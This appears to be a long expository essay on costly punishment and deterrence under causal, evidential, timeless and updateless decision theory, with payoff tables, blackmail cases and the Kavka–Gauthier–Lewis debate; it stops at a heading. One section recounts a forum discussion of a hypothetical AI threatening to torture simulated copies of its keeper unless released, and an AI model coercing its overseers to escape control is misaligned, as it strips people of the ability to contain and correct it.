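# Punishment and the signalling problem in timeless and updateless decision theory

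## The punishment problem and the decision theories applied to it

Costly punishment means accepting a loss to reduce the payoff of someone who has cheated or defected. Each act of punishment is hard to justify on its own, because the harm has already happened and punishing will not undo it. Yet people may hesitate to cheat an agent they expect to punish them, so an agent can benefit from being disposed to punish even though it loses each time it does so. Game theorists and philosophers of deterrence have worked on this problem for decades. Timeless and updateless decision theory, two accounts of rational choice that took shape on the web forum LessWrong in 2009, approach it differently, because an agent that follows either theory treats its choice as determining what other agents predict it will choose.

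### The two-stage game

In 2009 the participants in a discussion on that forum reduced the problem to a game with two players and two moves. The offender decides whether to cheat the responder for some gain, and the responder then decides whether to punish at a loss to itself. The participants gave no figures and specified only that a punished cheater ends up with a net loss. The figures below are illustrative and satisfy that condition. Anything derived from them here is arithmetic, not a result from the literature.

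If the offender does not cheat, both players get 0. If the offender cheats, the offender gains g = 4 and the responder loses h = 10. Punishment reduces the responder's payoff by c = 3 and the offender's by f = 6.

| What happens | Offender gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|
| No cheating | 0 | 0 |
| Cheating, no punishment | 4 | −10 |
| Cheating, then punishment | 4 − 6 = −2 | −10 − 3 = −13 |

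The standard way to solve a game like this is backward induction, which means working out the last move first and then treating it as settled. At the last move, the offender has already cheated. The responder gets −10 if it lets the matter drop and −13 if it punishes, so it lets the matter drop. The offender can work this out too, so it cheats and gets 4 instead of the 0 it would get for honesty.

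A second pair of strategies, "do not cheat" and "punish any cheating", is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. If the responder would punish, the offender gets −2 by cheating and 0 by not cheating. If the offender does not cheat, the responder loses nothing by planning to punish, because it never has to do so. Punishment need not be certain, since a cheater who is punished with probability p gets 4 − 6p on average, and so gains nothing by cheating when p is at least two thirds. The pair fails a stricter requirement, subgame perfect equilibrium, under which no player would gain by deviating at any point in the game, including points that are never reached. Once the offender has cheated, the responder loses 3 by punishing, so it would gain by deviating.

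The stricter requirement rests on the assumptions that the game is played only once, that the payoffs in the table include everything the players care about, and that the offender cannot observe the responder's reasoning. Whatever the responder announces beforehand, it remains free not to punish afterwards.

Before the offender moves, the responder would willingly give up that freedom. If it could bind itself to punish, and the offender knew this, the offender would stay honest and the responder would get 0 instead of −10. The responder would accept a loss of up to 10 for a device with that effect, but after the cheating it would accept a loss of up to 3 to be rid of the device. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that when the time comes, the agent no longer wants to carry out the plan that looked best in advance.

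The responder's tastes have not changed in between, however, unlike those of someone who resolves to diet and then wants cake. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, the long paper that sets out the first of the two theories, illustrates the difference with a game from the philosopher Edward McClennen. A player called Row moves first and can trust Column or play safe. Column does better by exploiting Row whichever Row does, so Row plays safe and each gets 2, although honoured trust would have given Row 4 and Column 3. McClennen lets Column buy a commitment device, at a price that might reduce its payoff from 3 to 2.8. Yudkowsky points out that the device must both fix Column's later move and let Row know that the move is fixed. Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast to resist the Sirens, needed only to restrain himself. A private resolution could leave Column with 1, its worst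 result. Likewise, in the punishment game, a responder that secretly resolves to punish, and faces an offender who expects no punishment, ends up with −13, which is worse than if it had made no resolution.

### Four rules for choosing

Backward induction has a view of rational choice built into it, and the view is close to causal decision theory (CDT). An agent that follows CDT chooses the act with the best expected causal consequences, given what it now knows. For each act a it computes

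Σ u(o) · P(o | do(a)),

the sum over outcomes o of the utility of the outcome times its probability if someone reached in and set the act to a, leaving everything earlier as it was. Since the cheating is earlier than the response, it stays fixed in the sum. The older rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), replaces do(a) with ordinary conditioning on a, so that the agent picks the act that it would be happiest to learn it had chosen.

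Timeless decision theory (TDT) keeps the causal machinery and changes what the agent imagines itself setting. The agent chooses as though setting the output of its decision computation wherever anyone runs or predicts that computation, after updating on what it has observed. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, motivates this with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both working out 123 × 456. Someone who knows exactly how each calculator is built, but has not done the sum, learns that the one on Mars shows 56,088 and at once expects the same on Venus. No signal has passed between them. The two displays share a cause of an unusual kind, the answer to the sum, and Yudkowsky gives such answers their own nodes in the causal graph. An agent's decision is the answer to a sum as well. TDT therefore has the agent compute

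Σ u(o) · P(this computation yields a □→ o | rest of universe),

where the box-arrow stands for "if this were so, that would follow". Changing the answer in imagination changes the agent's act and also every prediction that depends on the answer. For a prediction that is good but imperfect, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the computation to the prediction, a solution that he defends as pragmatic and concedes is "somewhat ad-hoc".

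Updateless decision theory (UDT) came from Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum. An agent that follows it chooses the whole policy, from observations to acts, that looks best from the prior, and follows it whatever it observes. A policy here is a rule that fixes what the agent does for each thing it might observe. In symbols, the agent picks the policy π that maximises

Σ P(w) · u(w, π),

where w ranges over all the ways the world might be, P is the probability that the agent gave them before observing anything, and u(w, π) is how well things go in w if the agent runs on π. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes the agent as a program that searches the worlds it cares about for every place where they call that program, and picks the output with the best results across all of them. The post contains no separate step of updating on evidence: worlds that never call the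 program with a given input simply make no difference to the choice for that input. The 2009 version settles one input at a time. A revision of February 2010 moved to optimising the global strategy, which is the form defined above.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Derek Parfit's hitchhiker illustrates the rules. A traveller is stranded in the desert and may die there. He has no money on him, so he can pay for a ride only after reaching town. A driver who is good at reading people will take him there only if she expects him to pay once they arrive. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) values the risk of death at −$1,000,000. In this example, the fare is $1,000.

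A traveller who follows CDT would refuse to pay once he is in town, because the ride is over and paying would only lose him $1,000. The driver foresees this and leaves him in the desert. A traveller who follows EDT does no better, because once he knows he is in town, refusing is better news than paying. Both travellers would gladly have committed themselves in advance to paying if they could.

UDT compares policies from the start. "Pay when in town" leads to −$1,000 and "refuse when in town" leads to −$1,000,000, so the traveller pays, and arriving in town gives him no reason to reconsider. The driver doesn't have to be infallible. If she reads him correctly with probability q, whichever policy he has, paying has the higher expected value when q exceeds about 50.03 per cent.

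A traveller who follows TDT also pays, but his reasoning is less direct because he updates on having arrived. When he imagines refusing, he imagines his decision computation producing a different output. The driver's prediction would then change too, and she would not have driven him. This contradicts the fact that he is in town, but in the argument for paying, the imagined change overrides that fact.

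TDT and UDT agree on this case. They differ when a policy's benefit exists only in a world that the agent's evidence has ruled out. In Dai's example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A UDT agent that sees heads pays, because the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 under the prior (half of $10,000 less half of $100). A TDT agent has updated on heads, sees nothing to gain from paying, and keeps its money. The punishment game falls awkwardly between these cases, because the hitchhiker pays after the prediction has worked in his favour, whereas the responder has to punish at a loss after deterrence has failed.

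Functional decision theory (FDT) is a later statement of the idea common to TDT and UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares define it in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as treating one's decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asking which output would yield the best outcome. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes FDT as a useful generalisation of the updateless principle of making the choices one's past self would have agreed to commit to.

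### The act and the disposition

None of this proves that the traveller who refuses to pay is irrational. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a decision theorist's critique, starts from what it calls standard lore in the field, that it would be better to be irrational in some situations, with blackmail as the leading example. On that view, a responder can grant that it would be better off as a known punisher and still be right to keep its 3 once cheated. Allan Gibbard and William Harper took this line in 1978 about Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the chooser to leave behind a second box containing a thousand. They said that irrational people will get rich if a good predictor rewards irrationality.

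Yudkowsky replies that the predictor pays according to the agent's decision, however the agent reaches it. An agent that left the second box behind because it always takes the first option in alphabetical order would also get the million. He argues that when the payoff depends only on the decision, an agent that foresees doing badly and wishes it ran on a different decision rule has a faulty rule, and he calls such an agent reflectively inconsistent. He does not think every such wish reveals a fault. If a superintelligence threatened to kill a child unless the parent chose by alphabetical order, any sensible parent would want to switch rules, even if the original rule was sound.

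The reply depends on the condition that only the decision counts. The driver meets this condition because she wants her fare and has no interest in the traveller's philosophy. An offender who weighs 4 against −2 may meet it too, but only if its expectation tracks what the responder would do. If the offender judges by the responder's nationality or a show of temper, for example, it can still treat a responder that would punish as one that would not. Yudkowsky similarly concedes that nothing in the description of McClennen's game makes Row a reliable predictor, so Column may need to take outward steps that Row can verify, as states do in diplomacy.

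*Reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a more conciliatory reading. It keeps the theories' recommendations but drops the claim that they amount to a new theory of rational choice, and explains the recommendations by a separate consideration, something like cooperation with one's past self. On this reading, a responder that punishes would be cooperating with its earlier self, which wanted cheaters to expect punishment.

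### Three reasons to punish

An agent might punish because it expects to gain by it later, either because others hear of the punishment and hold back or because the same offender returns and behaves. CDT favours punishing if doing so today saves the responder more than 3 in expected future losses, and game theorists model this case as a repeated game. The reasoning fails if everyone knows which round is the last and knows that the players reason by backward induction. Nobody punishes in the last round, because there is no later offender to deter. Punishing in the second-to-last round therefore deters nobody either, and the same argument applies to every earlier round.

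The deterrent value of a policy is a different reason to punish, because it depends on how the offender responds to the policy rather than on the effects of the punishment itself. In the two-stage game nothing comes afterwards, so punishing has no future benefit. The case for it has to rest on the difference between the 0 that a responder gets when a foreseen policy deters the offender and the −10 it gets otherwise. CDT gives this difference no weight once the cheating has happened.

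The responder may instead have a taste for punishing. Suppose it values seeing a cheater punished at 5. Punishing then leaves it with −13 + 5 = −8, which is better than the −10 from not punishing. By backward induction, the responder will punish, so the other player will not cheat. No unusual decision theory is needed, because the payoffs have changed.

Punishing for future benefit, from a taste for punishing, or because of a policy can look identical from outside, since in each case someone cheats and someone else accepts a loss to hurt the cheater. They differ in unusual cases, such as when the cheater could not have foreseen the punishment and nobody will ever hear about the encounter. Future benefit then gives no reason to punish, but a taste for punishing still does. A policy gives a reason only if it is worth having across all the cases it covers, including those where it deters nobody.

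### The exchange of 2010

These ideas came together briefly in a 2010 LessWrong discussion of an artificial intelligence that threatens to torture simulated copies of its keeper unless he releases it. One participant had proposed ignoring all blackmail while accepting mutually beneficial trades. Another asked what to do about a blackmailer that mistakes its victim for someone who does not follow TDT or UDT and has already begun the torture. A reply suggested either ignoring it or retaliating out of spite. Someone who liked the idea of retaliating wrote, "Splicing some altruistic punishment into TDT/UDT might overcome the signalling problem." The response was that no splicing would be needed, because if punishment is the right thing to do, "It ought to be emergent in a timeless decision theory". A later comment objected that the word "emergent" explains very little, and that punishment was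 only one of many options, with no special reason for TDT to prescribe it.

Altruistic punishment usually means punishment that benefits others but leaves the punisher worse off. Nobody in the exchange defined the signalling problem, but judging from the case of the mistaken blackmailer, it seems to be that a disposition to punish deters only those who know of it, and agents without the disposition have reason to fake it.

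The exchange mixes three questions that have separate answers. The first is whether TDT and UDT recommend punishing at all in a case like the two-stage game, where the cheating has already happened and no later round will make up for the punisher's loss. The second is how an offender could know that it faces a punisher. The hitchhiker problem stipulates that the driver has this kind of knowledge, and *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* suggests a less demanding version when it compares modelling another agent's decision function to judging that agent by its reputation. The third question, on which the two commenters disagreed, is whether punishment follows from the decision procedure itself or has to be added, either as a preference like the taste worth 5 above or as a rule that the agent obeys without working out its value.

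## When a timeless or updateless agent would punish

An updateless responder compares the policies "punish anyone who cheats" and "never punish" as they look before anyone has moved. The better policy depends on whom the responder is likely to meet. Suppose that a share r of the people in a position to cheat it are responsive offenders, who can predict what it would do and cheat only if they expect no punishment. A share s are stubborn offenders, who cheat whatever they expect, and the rest never cheat. The responder cannot tell in advance which kind it is facing.

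If its policy is to punish, the responsive offenders foresee this and stay honest. The stubborn ones cheat, and each of them costs the responder the harm h and then the expense c of punishing. On average the policy is worth −s(h + c). If its policy is never to punish, both kinds cheat and the responder loses h each time, which comes to −(r + s)h. Stubborn offenders do the same harm under either policy, so that harm cancels, and punishing is the better policy when

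r · h > s · c.

The left side of the condition is the harm that the policy prevents, and the right side is what the responder loses by punishing people it could not deter. An offender who cheats without being able to see the responder's policy counts as stubborn here. The condition and the figures that follow are calculated from these assumptions.

With h = 10 and c = 3, punishing is the better policy when there are more than three responsive offenders for every ten stubborn ones. If r = 0.5 and s = 0.2, punishing is worth −0.2 × 13 = −2.6 and never punishing is worth −0.7 × 10 = −7. If r = 0.05 and s = 0.9, punishing is worth −11.7 and never punishing is worth −9.5, so an updateless responder does not punish the cheating. UDT therefore has no general rule to punish. A participant in the 2009 discussion made this point without numbers, saying that a UDT agent will not punish if the burden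 of punishing would make that policy worse than leniency.

When someone cheats a responder whose policy is to punish, the responder can infer that the offender is stubborn and that punishing will only lose it 3. In the population with r = 0.5, it punishes anyway, because the comparison that favoured the policy already included the expected loss from such punishments, 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. That loss is smaller than the 5 the policy saves by deterring responsive offenders.

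An updateless agent can still use evidence, because its policy can assign different responses to different observations. If it can tell a drunk stranger from a regular customer, it can apply the condition to each group separately, although sparing people who are visibly stubborn would give others a reason to become stubborn. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) note in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that conditioning on what one has observed is usually the best policy. But conditioning on an observation and choosing a policy without doing so can lead to different choices when the chance of making the observation depends on the policy, as the chance of being cheated does here.

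### Punishing some of the time

The responder can deter cheating at less loss to itself by punishing only some cheaters. A responsive offender stays honest once the probability of punishment p exceeds g/f, which is two thirds with the payoffs of the two-stage game. The responder then loses h + pc on average to each stubborn offender, instead of h + c. With p just above two thirds, the average loss from punishing a stubborn offender falls from 3 to about 2, and the policy is worth adopting when there are more than two responsive offenders for every ten stubborn ones.

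| Responsive (r) | Stubborn (s) | Never punish | Always punish | Punish just over 2/3 of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −7 | −2.6 | about −2.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | −5 | −5.2 | about −4.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | −9.5 | −11.7 | about −10.8 |

In the middle row, always punishing is worse for the responder than never punishing, but punishing occasionally is better. Punishing less than two thirds of the time is a bad idea, however. If the responder in the top row punishes half the time, the responsive offenders keep cheating and it also incurs the loss from punishing them. It ends up with −0.7 × 11.5 = −8.05, which is worse than never punishing.

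Strictly speaking, no probability is best, because the responder could always lower any figure above two thirds slightly without losing deterrence, and at exactly two thirds the offender has no reason to prefer honesty. In practice the responder would want a margin above two thirds, because offenders differ in what they stand to gain. One who would gain 5 stays honest only if p exceeds five sixths.

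To randomise, the responder needs a source of randomness, such as a die. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, suggest modelling a random policy as one in which the agent observes such a source before it acts. If the die comes up "punish", the responder faces the original problem again, because the harm is already done and punishing will still lose it 3. Randomising therefore lowers the responder's expected loss, but the responder must still be an agent that punishes at a loss when the die comes up that way.

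### Why TDT has difficulty

In the 2009 discussion, Yudkowsky said that a UDT responder would punish, and that TDT has trouble with the case. The responder initially believed that the offender would not cheat if it expected punishment. If the responder is one that punishes, the offender's cheating means that this belief was wrong, and once a TDT agent has updated on that, it may have no motive left to punish. If this offender's choice never depended on the responder's, the offender cheats whichever answer the responder's computation produces, so punishing only loses the responder 3.

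Parfit's hitchhiker also updates, and TDT still has him pay. Being in town is consistent with his belief that the driver reads people well and gives lifts to those who will pay, so he can still think that she would have left him in the desert if he were someone who refuses. The responder's evidence, by contrast, is evidence against the dependence that made punishing worthwhile.

Yudkowsky attributed the problem to a limit of TDT, which is guaranteed to do as well as possible only when an agent's payoff depends solely on the decision it actually makes under the conditions it actually meets. A successful deterrer's payoff of 0 depends on what it would have done in a situation that never arose, so the guarantee does not apply.

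He claimed only that the motive *may* disappear, and he seems right to be cautious. Take the population with r = 0.5 and s = 0.2, and suppose that a TDT responder treats cheating as it treats the hitchhiker's arrival in town, letting the imagined output override the observation whenever the offender is responsive. If it starts by assuming that offenders expect no punishment, five out of every seven cheaters are responsive. Those five would have stayed honest if it punished, so punishing is worth −13 × 2/7, or about −3.7, against −10 for letting the matter drop. It therefore decides to punish, but only stubborn offenders cheat a responder that punishes. Once it notices its own decision, it infers that this offender is stubborn and that punishing will only leave it 3 worse off, so it changes its mind. Responsive offenders would have foreseen that too and cheated, so the reasoning starts again.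 A UDT responder avoids this loop because it never uses the cheating to infer what kind of offender it has met.

A classification by MacDermott and colleagues helps to locate the fault. It separates whether an agent conditions on its observations from what the agent imagines changing when it considers an act, which may be a physical event or the logical output of its decision procedure. In one of their test cases, a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the predictor fills the million-dollar box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the other box behind. An agent that reasons about logical outputs but conditions on what it sees takes both boxes, because it can already see the million and gains nothing by refusing the extra thousand.

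The hitchhiker in town is in much the same position as someone looking at a full box, and TDT has him pay only because the imagined output overrides what he observes. TDT's formula doesn't specify how far the output should override the observation when the observation itself casts doubt on the other party's ability to predict, so its success with the hitchhiker seems more fragile than it first appears.

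### Cheating that should have been impossible

UDT has its own problem if deterrence is perfect. If the responder is certain that every offender is responsive and predicts without error, it loses nothing by adopting a policy of punishing, because nobody ever cheats. But if somebody does cheat, the responder sees something its assumptions rule out, since an offender who foresaw punishment would have stayed honest.

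One participant in the 2009 discussion had said that a UDT responder would simply punish, but later had doubts. The responder might reason that no copy of itself could ever be cheated, so its choice in that situation would appear to make no difference, and it might as well not punish. A good predictor would foresee this and cheat, bringing about the situation the responder had thought impossible.

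Part of the difficulty comes from describing the prediction carelessly. MacDermott and colleagues consider a predictor that fills the transparent box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box. An agent that takes one box if and only if the million is missing will falsify every prediction about itself. They instead treat an accurate prediction as depending on the agent's decision rule, including what it would do after a particular observation, rather than on the act it ends up performing. In the punishment game, the offender predicts what the responder would do if cheated. That question has an answer even if the offender never cheats, so the responder can compare its two policies without contradiction. Punishing is worth 0 and never punishing is worth −rh.

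That reasoning identifies the policy the responder should adopt, but the responder still faces a cheater, which its premises rule out. A participant in the thread replied that the responder never needs to be certain that the threat of punishment will work. A sensible responder gives some probability to stubborn offenders from the beginning, so its policy already allows for cheating. If everyone is either responsive or stubborn, punishing remains the better policy with these payoffs until the stubborn share passes 10/13, or about 77 per cent. A responder that began by thinking deterrence almost certain could therefore greatly underestimate the stubborn share and still have the right policy.

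This reply works well for ordinary uncertainty about what sort of person the offender is, but less well if the responder believes it has *proved* how the offender will react. The same participant added that UDT has no logical certainties, because it does not update on logical conclusions either. Someone objected that a responder that ignored its own calculation of the offender's reaction would be in trouble, and asked what happens if the cheating shows that the responder was mistaken about which algorithm the offender runs. The answer was that a decision algorithm should never be mistaken, only uncertain, and that a responder can use a calculation's result in its policy while still considering what it would do if the result had been different. That is plausible, but the thread gives no procedure for doing so. Soares and Fallenstein later reported that nobody had a fully satisfactory account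 of such logical counterfactuals, and nine years after them, MacDermott and colleagues still could not say how an agent would learn the facts it needs for them.

Soares and Fallenstein also remark that an agent that selects policies acts, in a sense, as if it could not tell whether it is really observing an event or is part of somebody else's prediction. This suggests another way to understand an impossible observation. If an offender predicts the responder by running a copy of it, the copy observes cheating in the offender's simulation, and its answer determines whether the offender really cheats. A responder that thinks "this cannot be happening" may be that copy, so it has good reason to answer "punish". This reasoning is less helpful against an offender who relies on a general impression of the responder instead of running a copy.

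### Choosing a policy and choosing an output

TDT reasons about logical outputs without choosing a whole policy. Two blackmail cases from Soares and Fallenstein show what an agent would miss if it chose a whole policy without reasoning about logical outputs.

In *counterfactual blackmail*, an honest researcher obtains the source code of a wealthy artificial agent that trades stocks, and can use the code to predict what the agent will do. He has a computer virus that would cost both of them at least $150 million. Once he deploys it, the agent can stop it only by sending him $100 million within a day. He dislikes risk and will deploy the virus only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay.

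A CDT agent pays once the virus is out, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can read this in its code, so he deploys the virus. He would not deploy it if the agent would refuse. Like punishing, refusing makes a bad situation worse after the fact, here by $50 million, to prevent it from arising. The earlier calculation applies, with 100 in place of h and 50 in place of c. A policy of refusing is better unless blackmailers who deploy the virus regardless are more than twice as common as those who deploy it only if the agent would pay.

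An agent can get this case right without any new view of causation. Soares and Fallenstein describe a variant of CDT that picks the policy with the best causal consequences and then applies it to whatever it observes. The researcher examines the agent's code before deciding, so the agent's policy is one cause of his decision, and so this updateless CDT refuses to pay.

In *retro blackmail*, the researcher now has an old copy of the agent's original code, and the agent has a chance to modify itself before he decides whether to deploy the virus. He takes this chance into account. The agent would be better off making itself unable ever to pay, because the researcher would predict this from the old code.

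A CDT agent declines to make the modification because it reasons that the researcher is examining a separate copy, which it can't causally influence. If the copy would have chosen to modify itself, no blackmail will come and the agent doesn't need the modification. Otherwise, blackmail is coming and the agent should remain able to pay. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that such an agent might consistently be willing to spend $49 million to prevent the improvement. Updateless CDT also pays the blackmailer, because selecting a policy doesn't connect the agent's choice to the old copy's. To make that connection, the agent has to treat itself as choosing the algorithm's output wherever the algorithm is run, as TDT and UDT do.

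MacDermott and colleagues find the same division in simpler cases. An updateless version of CDT takes only the million in the transparent-box problem but defects against an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that reasons about logical outputs but still conditions on its observations takes both boxes and cooperates with its copy. They add that selecting a policy has no effect if the agent still conditions on what it has seen, so it must both select a policy and stop conditioning on its observations to act as it would have wanted to commit to acting.

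The timing of the prediction matters for punishment in the same way. Updateless CDT supports punishing, under the condition already given, if the offender studies the responder as it now is. If the offender's prediction came from a copy made last year, updateless CDT holds the offender's expectations fixed and counts punishment as a pure loss. UDT gives the same answer in both cases.

Soares and Fallenstein accept that a CDT responder would want to repair itself by rewriting its own code, but show that the repair would cover only offenders whom the rewrite can causally affect. If it could rewrite itself today, it would punish offenders who inspect it from now on but spare those who inspected it earlier. Anyone holding an old copy of its code could go on cheating it.

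### Punishment that costs more than it prevents

A LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's 2010 paper includes a case that tests these results. Someone collecting everyday versions of Newcomb's problem asked whether one should punish a criminal when doing so costs more than all the crimes he could ever commit. Letting him go saves the difference. But if criminals expect to be let go whenever punishment costs more, they have no reason to hold back.

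Suppose that punishing costs 12 and prevents later crimes that would do 4 in harm, for a net cost of 8. A CDT agent would not punish. For a UDT agent, the net cost replaces c. With r = 0.5 and s = 0.2, the policy of punishing is worth −0.2 × (10 + 8) = −3.6, much better than the −7 from not punishing, and it remains the better policy until the net cost reaches rh/s = 25. With r = 0.05 and s = 0.9, the limit is about 0.56, so the UDT agent lets the criminal go, as the CDT agent does.

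The contributor conceded that reputation might explain some punishment that requires a large sacrifice, without any help from unusual decision theories, and therefore proposed a harder version in which punishing is a net loss even after counting its effects on the criminal and on the others it deters. The answer depends largely on who these others are. If they are the people who will hear of this punishment and refrain from crime, the tally already includes everything CDT can count, but UDT may still recommend punishing because of the people who refrained earlier, when they foresaw the policy. If the tally also includes those people and is still negative, the policy is a net loss across all the cases it covers, and UDT rejects it too.

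That safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because the limit on the loss a responder will accept to punish rises as stubborn offenders become rarer. If half of those in a position to cheat are responsive and one in a thousand is stubborn, the limit is 5,000, five hundred times the harm done by the original offence. The responder would first look for a punishment with a smaller loss. If none would deter, UDT recommends threatening the one with the enormous loss and carrying it out in the rare case where the threat fails.

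### The paradoxes of deterrence

Philosophers encountered this problem when thinking about nuclear weapons. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that sees the threat of retaliation as its only reliable protection against nuclear attack. It cannot bluff, because its rival would probably learn the truth through leaks or espionage. Yet the nation recognises that, if attacked, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because doing so would kill many millions of innocent people and might endanger the whole human race.

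Kavka calls this a special deterrent situation. To prevent a terrible offence, the defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people, and that intention would very likely deter the offence. The threatened harm is at most roughly equal to the harm prevented, and carrying out the threat would be wrong. In the punishment game, c is then at most about as large as h, so retaliating is the better policy whenever potential attackers are more likely to be responsive than stubborn. An updateless nation whose values already count the innocent dead on both sides would adopt this policy and would retaliate if deterrence failed.

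Kavka does not go so far. His first paradox is that it can be right to form an intention to do what one knows would be wrong. This contradicts the seemingly obvious principle that intending a wrong is itself wrong. He thinks the principle is appealing because ordinary intentions have important effects only through the acts they lead to. A deterrent intention affects other people whether or not anyone carries it out, and it is "self-stultifying" because the agent forms it to prevent the occasion for acting on it.

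Kavka's second paradox concerns whether a rational and moral agent could form such an intention. He describes this agent as "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". An agent can rationally intend to do something only if its disposition to do it rests on what it takes to be reasons for doing it. The nation has reasons to *have* the intention, but it has no adequate reason to retaliate and knows this. However firmly it vowed to retaliate, it would only be trying to form the intention.

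David Gauthier drew the opposite conclusion in 1984. As MacIntosh (1991) summarises his argument in *Retaliation Rationalized*, forming the intention to retaliate is rational because it best serves the agent's ends, and if the intention is rational, so is carrying it out, even though the act on its own does not best serve those ends. Retaliating after deterrence has failed would therefore be rational. UDT has a similar implication for punishing a stubborn offender, and Soares and Fallenstein name Gauthier's later work as a forerunner of choosing by policy.

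David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, agrees that it may be right to form the intention to retaliate but denies that this does anything to justify retaliation. He sees no inconsistency in approving of the intention and condemning the act: "To form an intention today is one thing. To retaliate tomorrow is something else." He finds it sad that forming the intention, which one should do, may cause one to retaliate, which one should not do. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, places Lewis with Kavka among those who judge the threat and its use separately, and himself with Gauthier among those who think that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no further justification.

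Lewis raises a point in support of Gauthier. Implanting an intention in oneself seems to require implanting a desire that would move one to act on it, and acting on it would then serve one's desires after all. He answers that the new desire might not fit with the agent's other desires, in which case retaliating would satisfy it without serving the agent's desires as a whole. The responder with a taste for punishing worth 5 has such a desire, and whether its punishing is rational by Lewis's standard depends on how well the taste fits with everything else it wants.

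Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, returned to the dispute with an example adapted from Hume. Two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart, and each does better if they harvest together. The farmer whose crops ripen first is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, he gains nothing by helping in return. He is a poor liar, and the neighbour will help only if he receives a sincere assurance. Gauthier argues that the farmer has good reason to keep his word because giving the assurance and honouring it is the best course of action he can choose. Giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it would be better still, but nobody can choose that combination because giving the assurance sincerely requires intending to honour it.

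Gauthier then considers the objection that the farmer should be able to give the assurance, but only by acquiring a useful false belief about what is rational. This is a form of Lewis's position that a rational disposition can lead to irrational acts. Gauthier replies that being rational, unlike having a bad back, does not make any acts impossible for a person, because a rational person is someone who chooses among possible acts on the basis of reasons. He thinks people should suspect they are mistaken about their reasons if successfully following them predictably defeats the aim those reasons come from. But he concedes that no account can always guarantee the best life to someone who acts on good reasons, since people deliberate from different points in time.

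Even after he returns the favour, the farmer is better off than if he had given no assurance and harvested alone, whereas a responder that punishes a stubborn offender is worse off than if it had never adopted the policy. According to MacIntosh (2013), Gauthier's 1984 theory was meant to count both assurances and deterrent threats as rational, while his 1994 theory covered only assurances. This difference resembles the one between UDT, which handles both the hitchhiker and the punisher, and TDT, which handles the hitchhiker but not the punisher.

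MacIntosh thinks that neither of Gauthier's theories achieves what Gauthier wanted and that both approve the same acts as the orthodox view. He proposes that when forming an intention would serve an agent's aim, the agent should first change that aim into one that carrying out the intention would serve. The responder would come to want cheaters punished, and could then punish them without acting against its aim. This avoids the objection about irrational acts, but only by changing the agent's values.

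Lewis's objection still holds in one respect, because UDT doesn't prove that an act is rational just because it belongs to the best policy. Someone who evaluates acts one at a time can accept every figure above and still call the punishment irrational. But that person's advice is useful only to a responder that has time beforehand to form the intention to punish and, if Kavka is right, some way to become less than fully rational. A responder that first thinks about punishment after someone has cheated it has had no such opportunity. If the offender predicted its response from an old copy of the responder's code, the opportunity may have passed before the responder knew there was anything to decide.

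## The offender who reasons the same way

The calculations so far took the share of stubborn offenders in the population as given. In the 2009 discussion, Wei Dai raised a difficulty for his own theory, which is that an offender can become stubborn on purpose. An offender who follows UDT can reason about the responder as the responder reasons about it. It resolves to cheat whatever it predicts the responder will do, expecting the responder to foresee this and conclude that punishing is pointless. If the responder does conclude that, the offender gets 4 and the responder gets −10, as under backward induction.

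### The game between policies

If both players choose their policies before anyone moves, the two-stage game can be written as a table of policies. Each cell gives the offender's payoff and then the responder's.

| | Responder punishes any cheating | Responder never punishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Offender never cheats** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Offender always cheats** | −2, −13 | 4, −10 |

"Never cheat" and "punish any cheating" form a Nash equilibrium, as before. So do "always cheat" and "never punish", because the offender would drop from 4 to 0 by becoming honest and the responder would drop from −10 to −13 by punishing. "Never cheat" also forms an equilibrium with punishing any cheating with a probability of at least g/f, which is two thirds here. There are no other equilibria, because if the offender cheats with any positive probability, the responder does best never to punish, and the offender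 then does best to cheat every time.

Dai first said the problem was that UDT turns games with successive moves into games with simultaneous moves, which have more equilibria. Another participant replied that game theorists routinely make this conversion, and that the stricter test of subgame perfection is what excludes the deterrent equilibrium. Dai accepted the correction and said instead that backward induction no longer seems reasonable under UDT, and that it is unclear what else could narrow down the solutions.

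UDT removes the time inconsistency by letting the responder stick to a plan even when carrying it out would leave it worse off, but an offender who follows UDT may stick to such a plan too. Each has a best policy according to its own prior, which includes some opinion about the other player. But the two priors may differ, so an offender who expects leniency can meet a responder that expects honesty.

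Giving up backward induction has some support from experiments. A participant in the discussion cited the economists Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked for the view that people in laboratory games usually settle into a Nash equilibrium with practice, but often not a subgame perfect one. This is a reason to drop subgame perfection as a prediction of how people play, but it doesn't show which Nash equilibrium to expect.

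The responder might try to avoid the choice by reading the offender's policy and punishing everyone except those who would cheat regardless. Against any given offender, this does at least as well as either column of the table, but it gives offenders a reason to commit to cheating regardless. Similarly, an offender who cheats only when the responder would let it pass does at least as well as either row of the table, but gives the responder a reason to commit to punishing. Each player therefore wants the other to adapt to its policy.

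### Racing to commit

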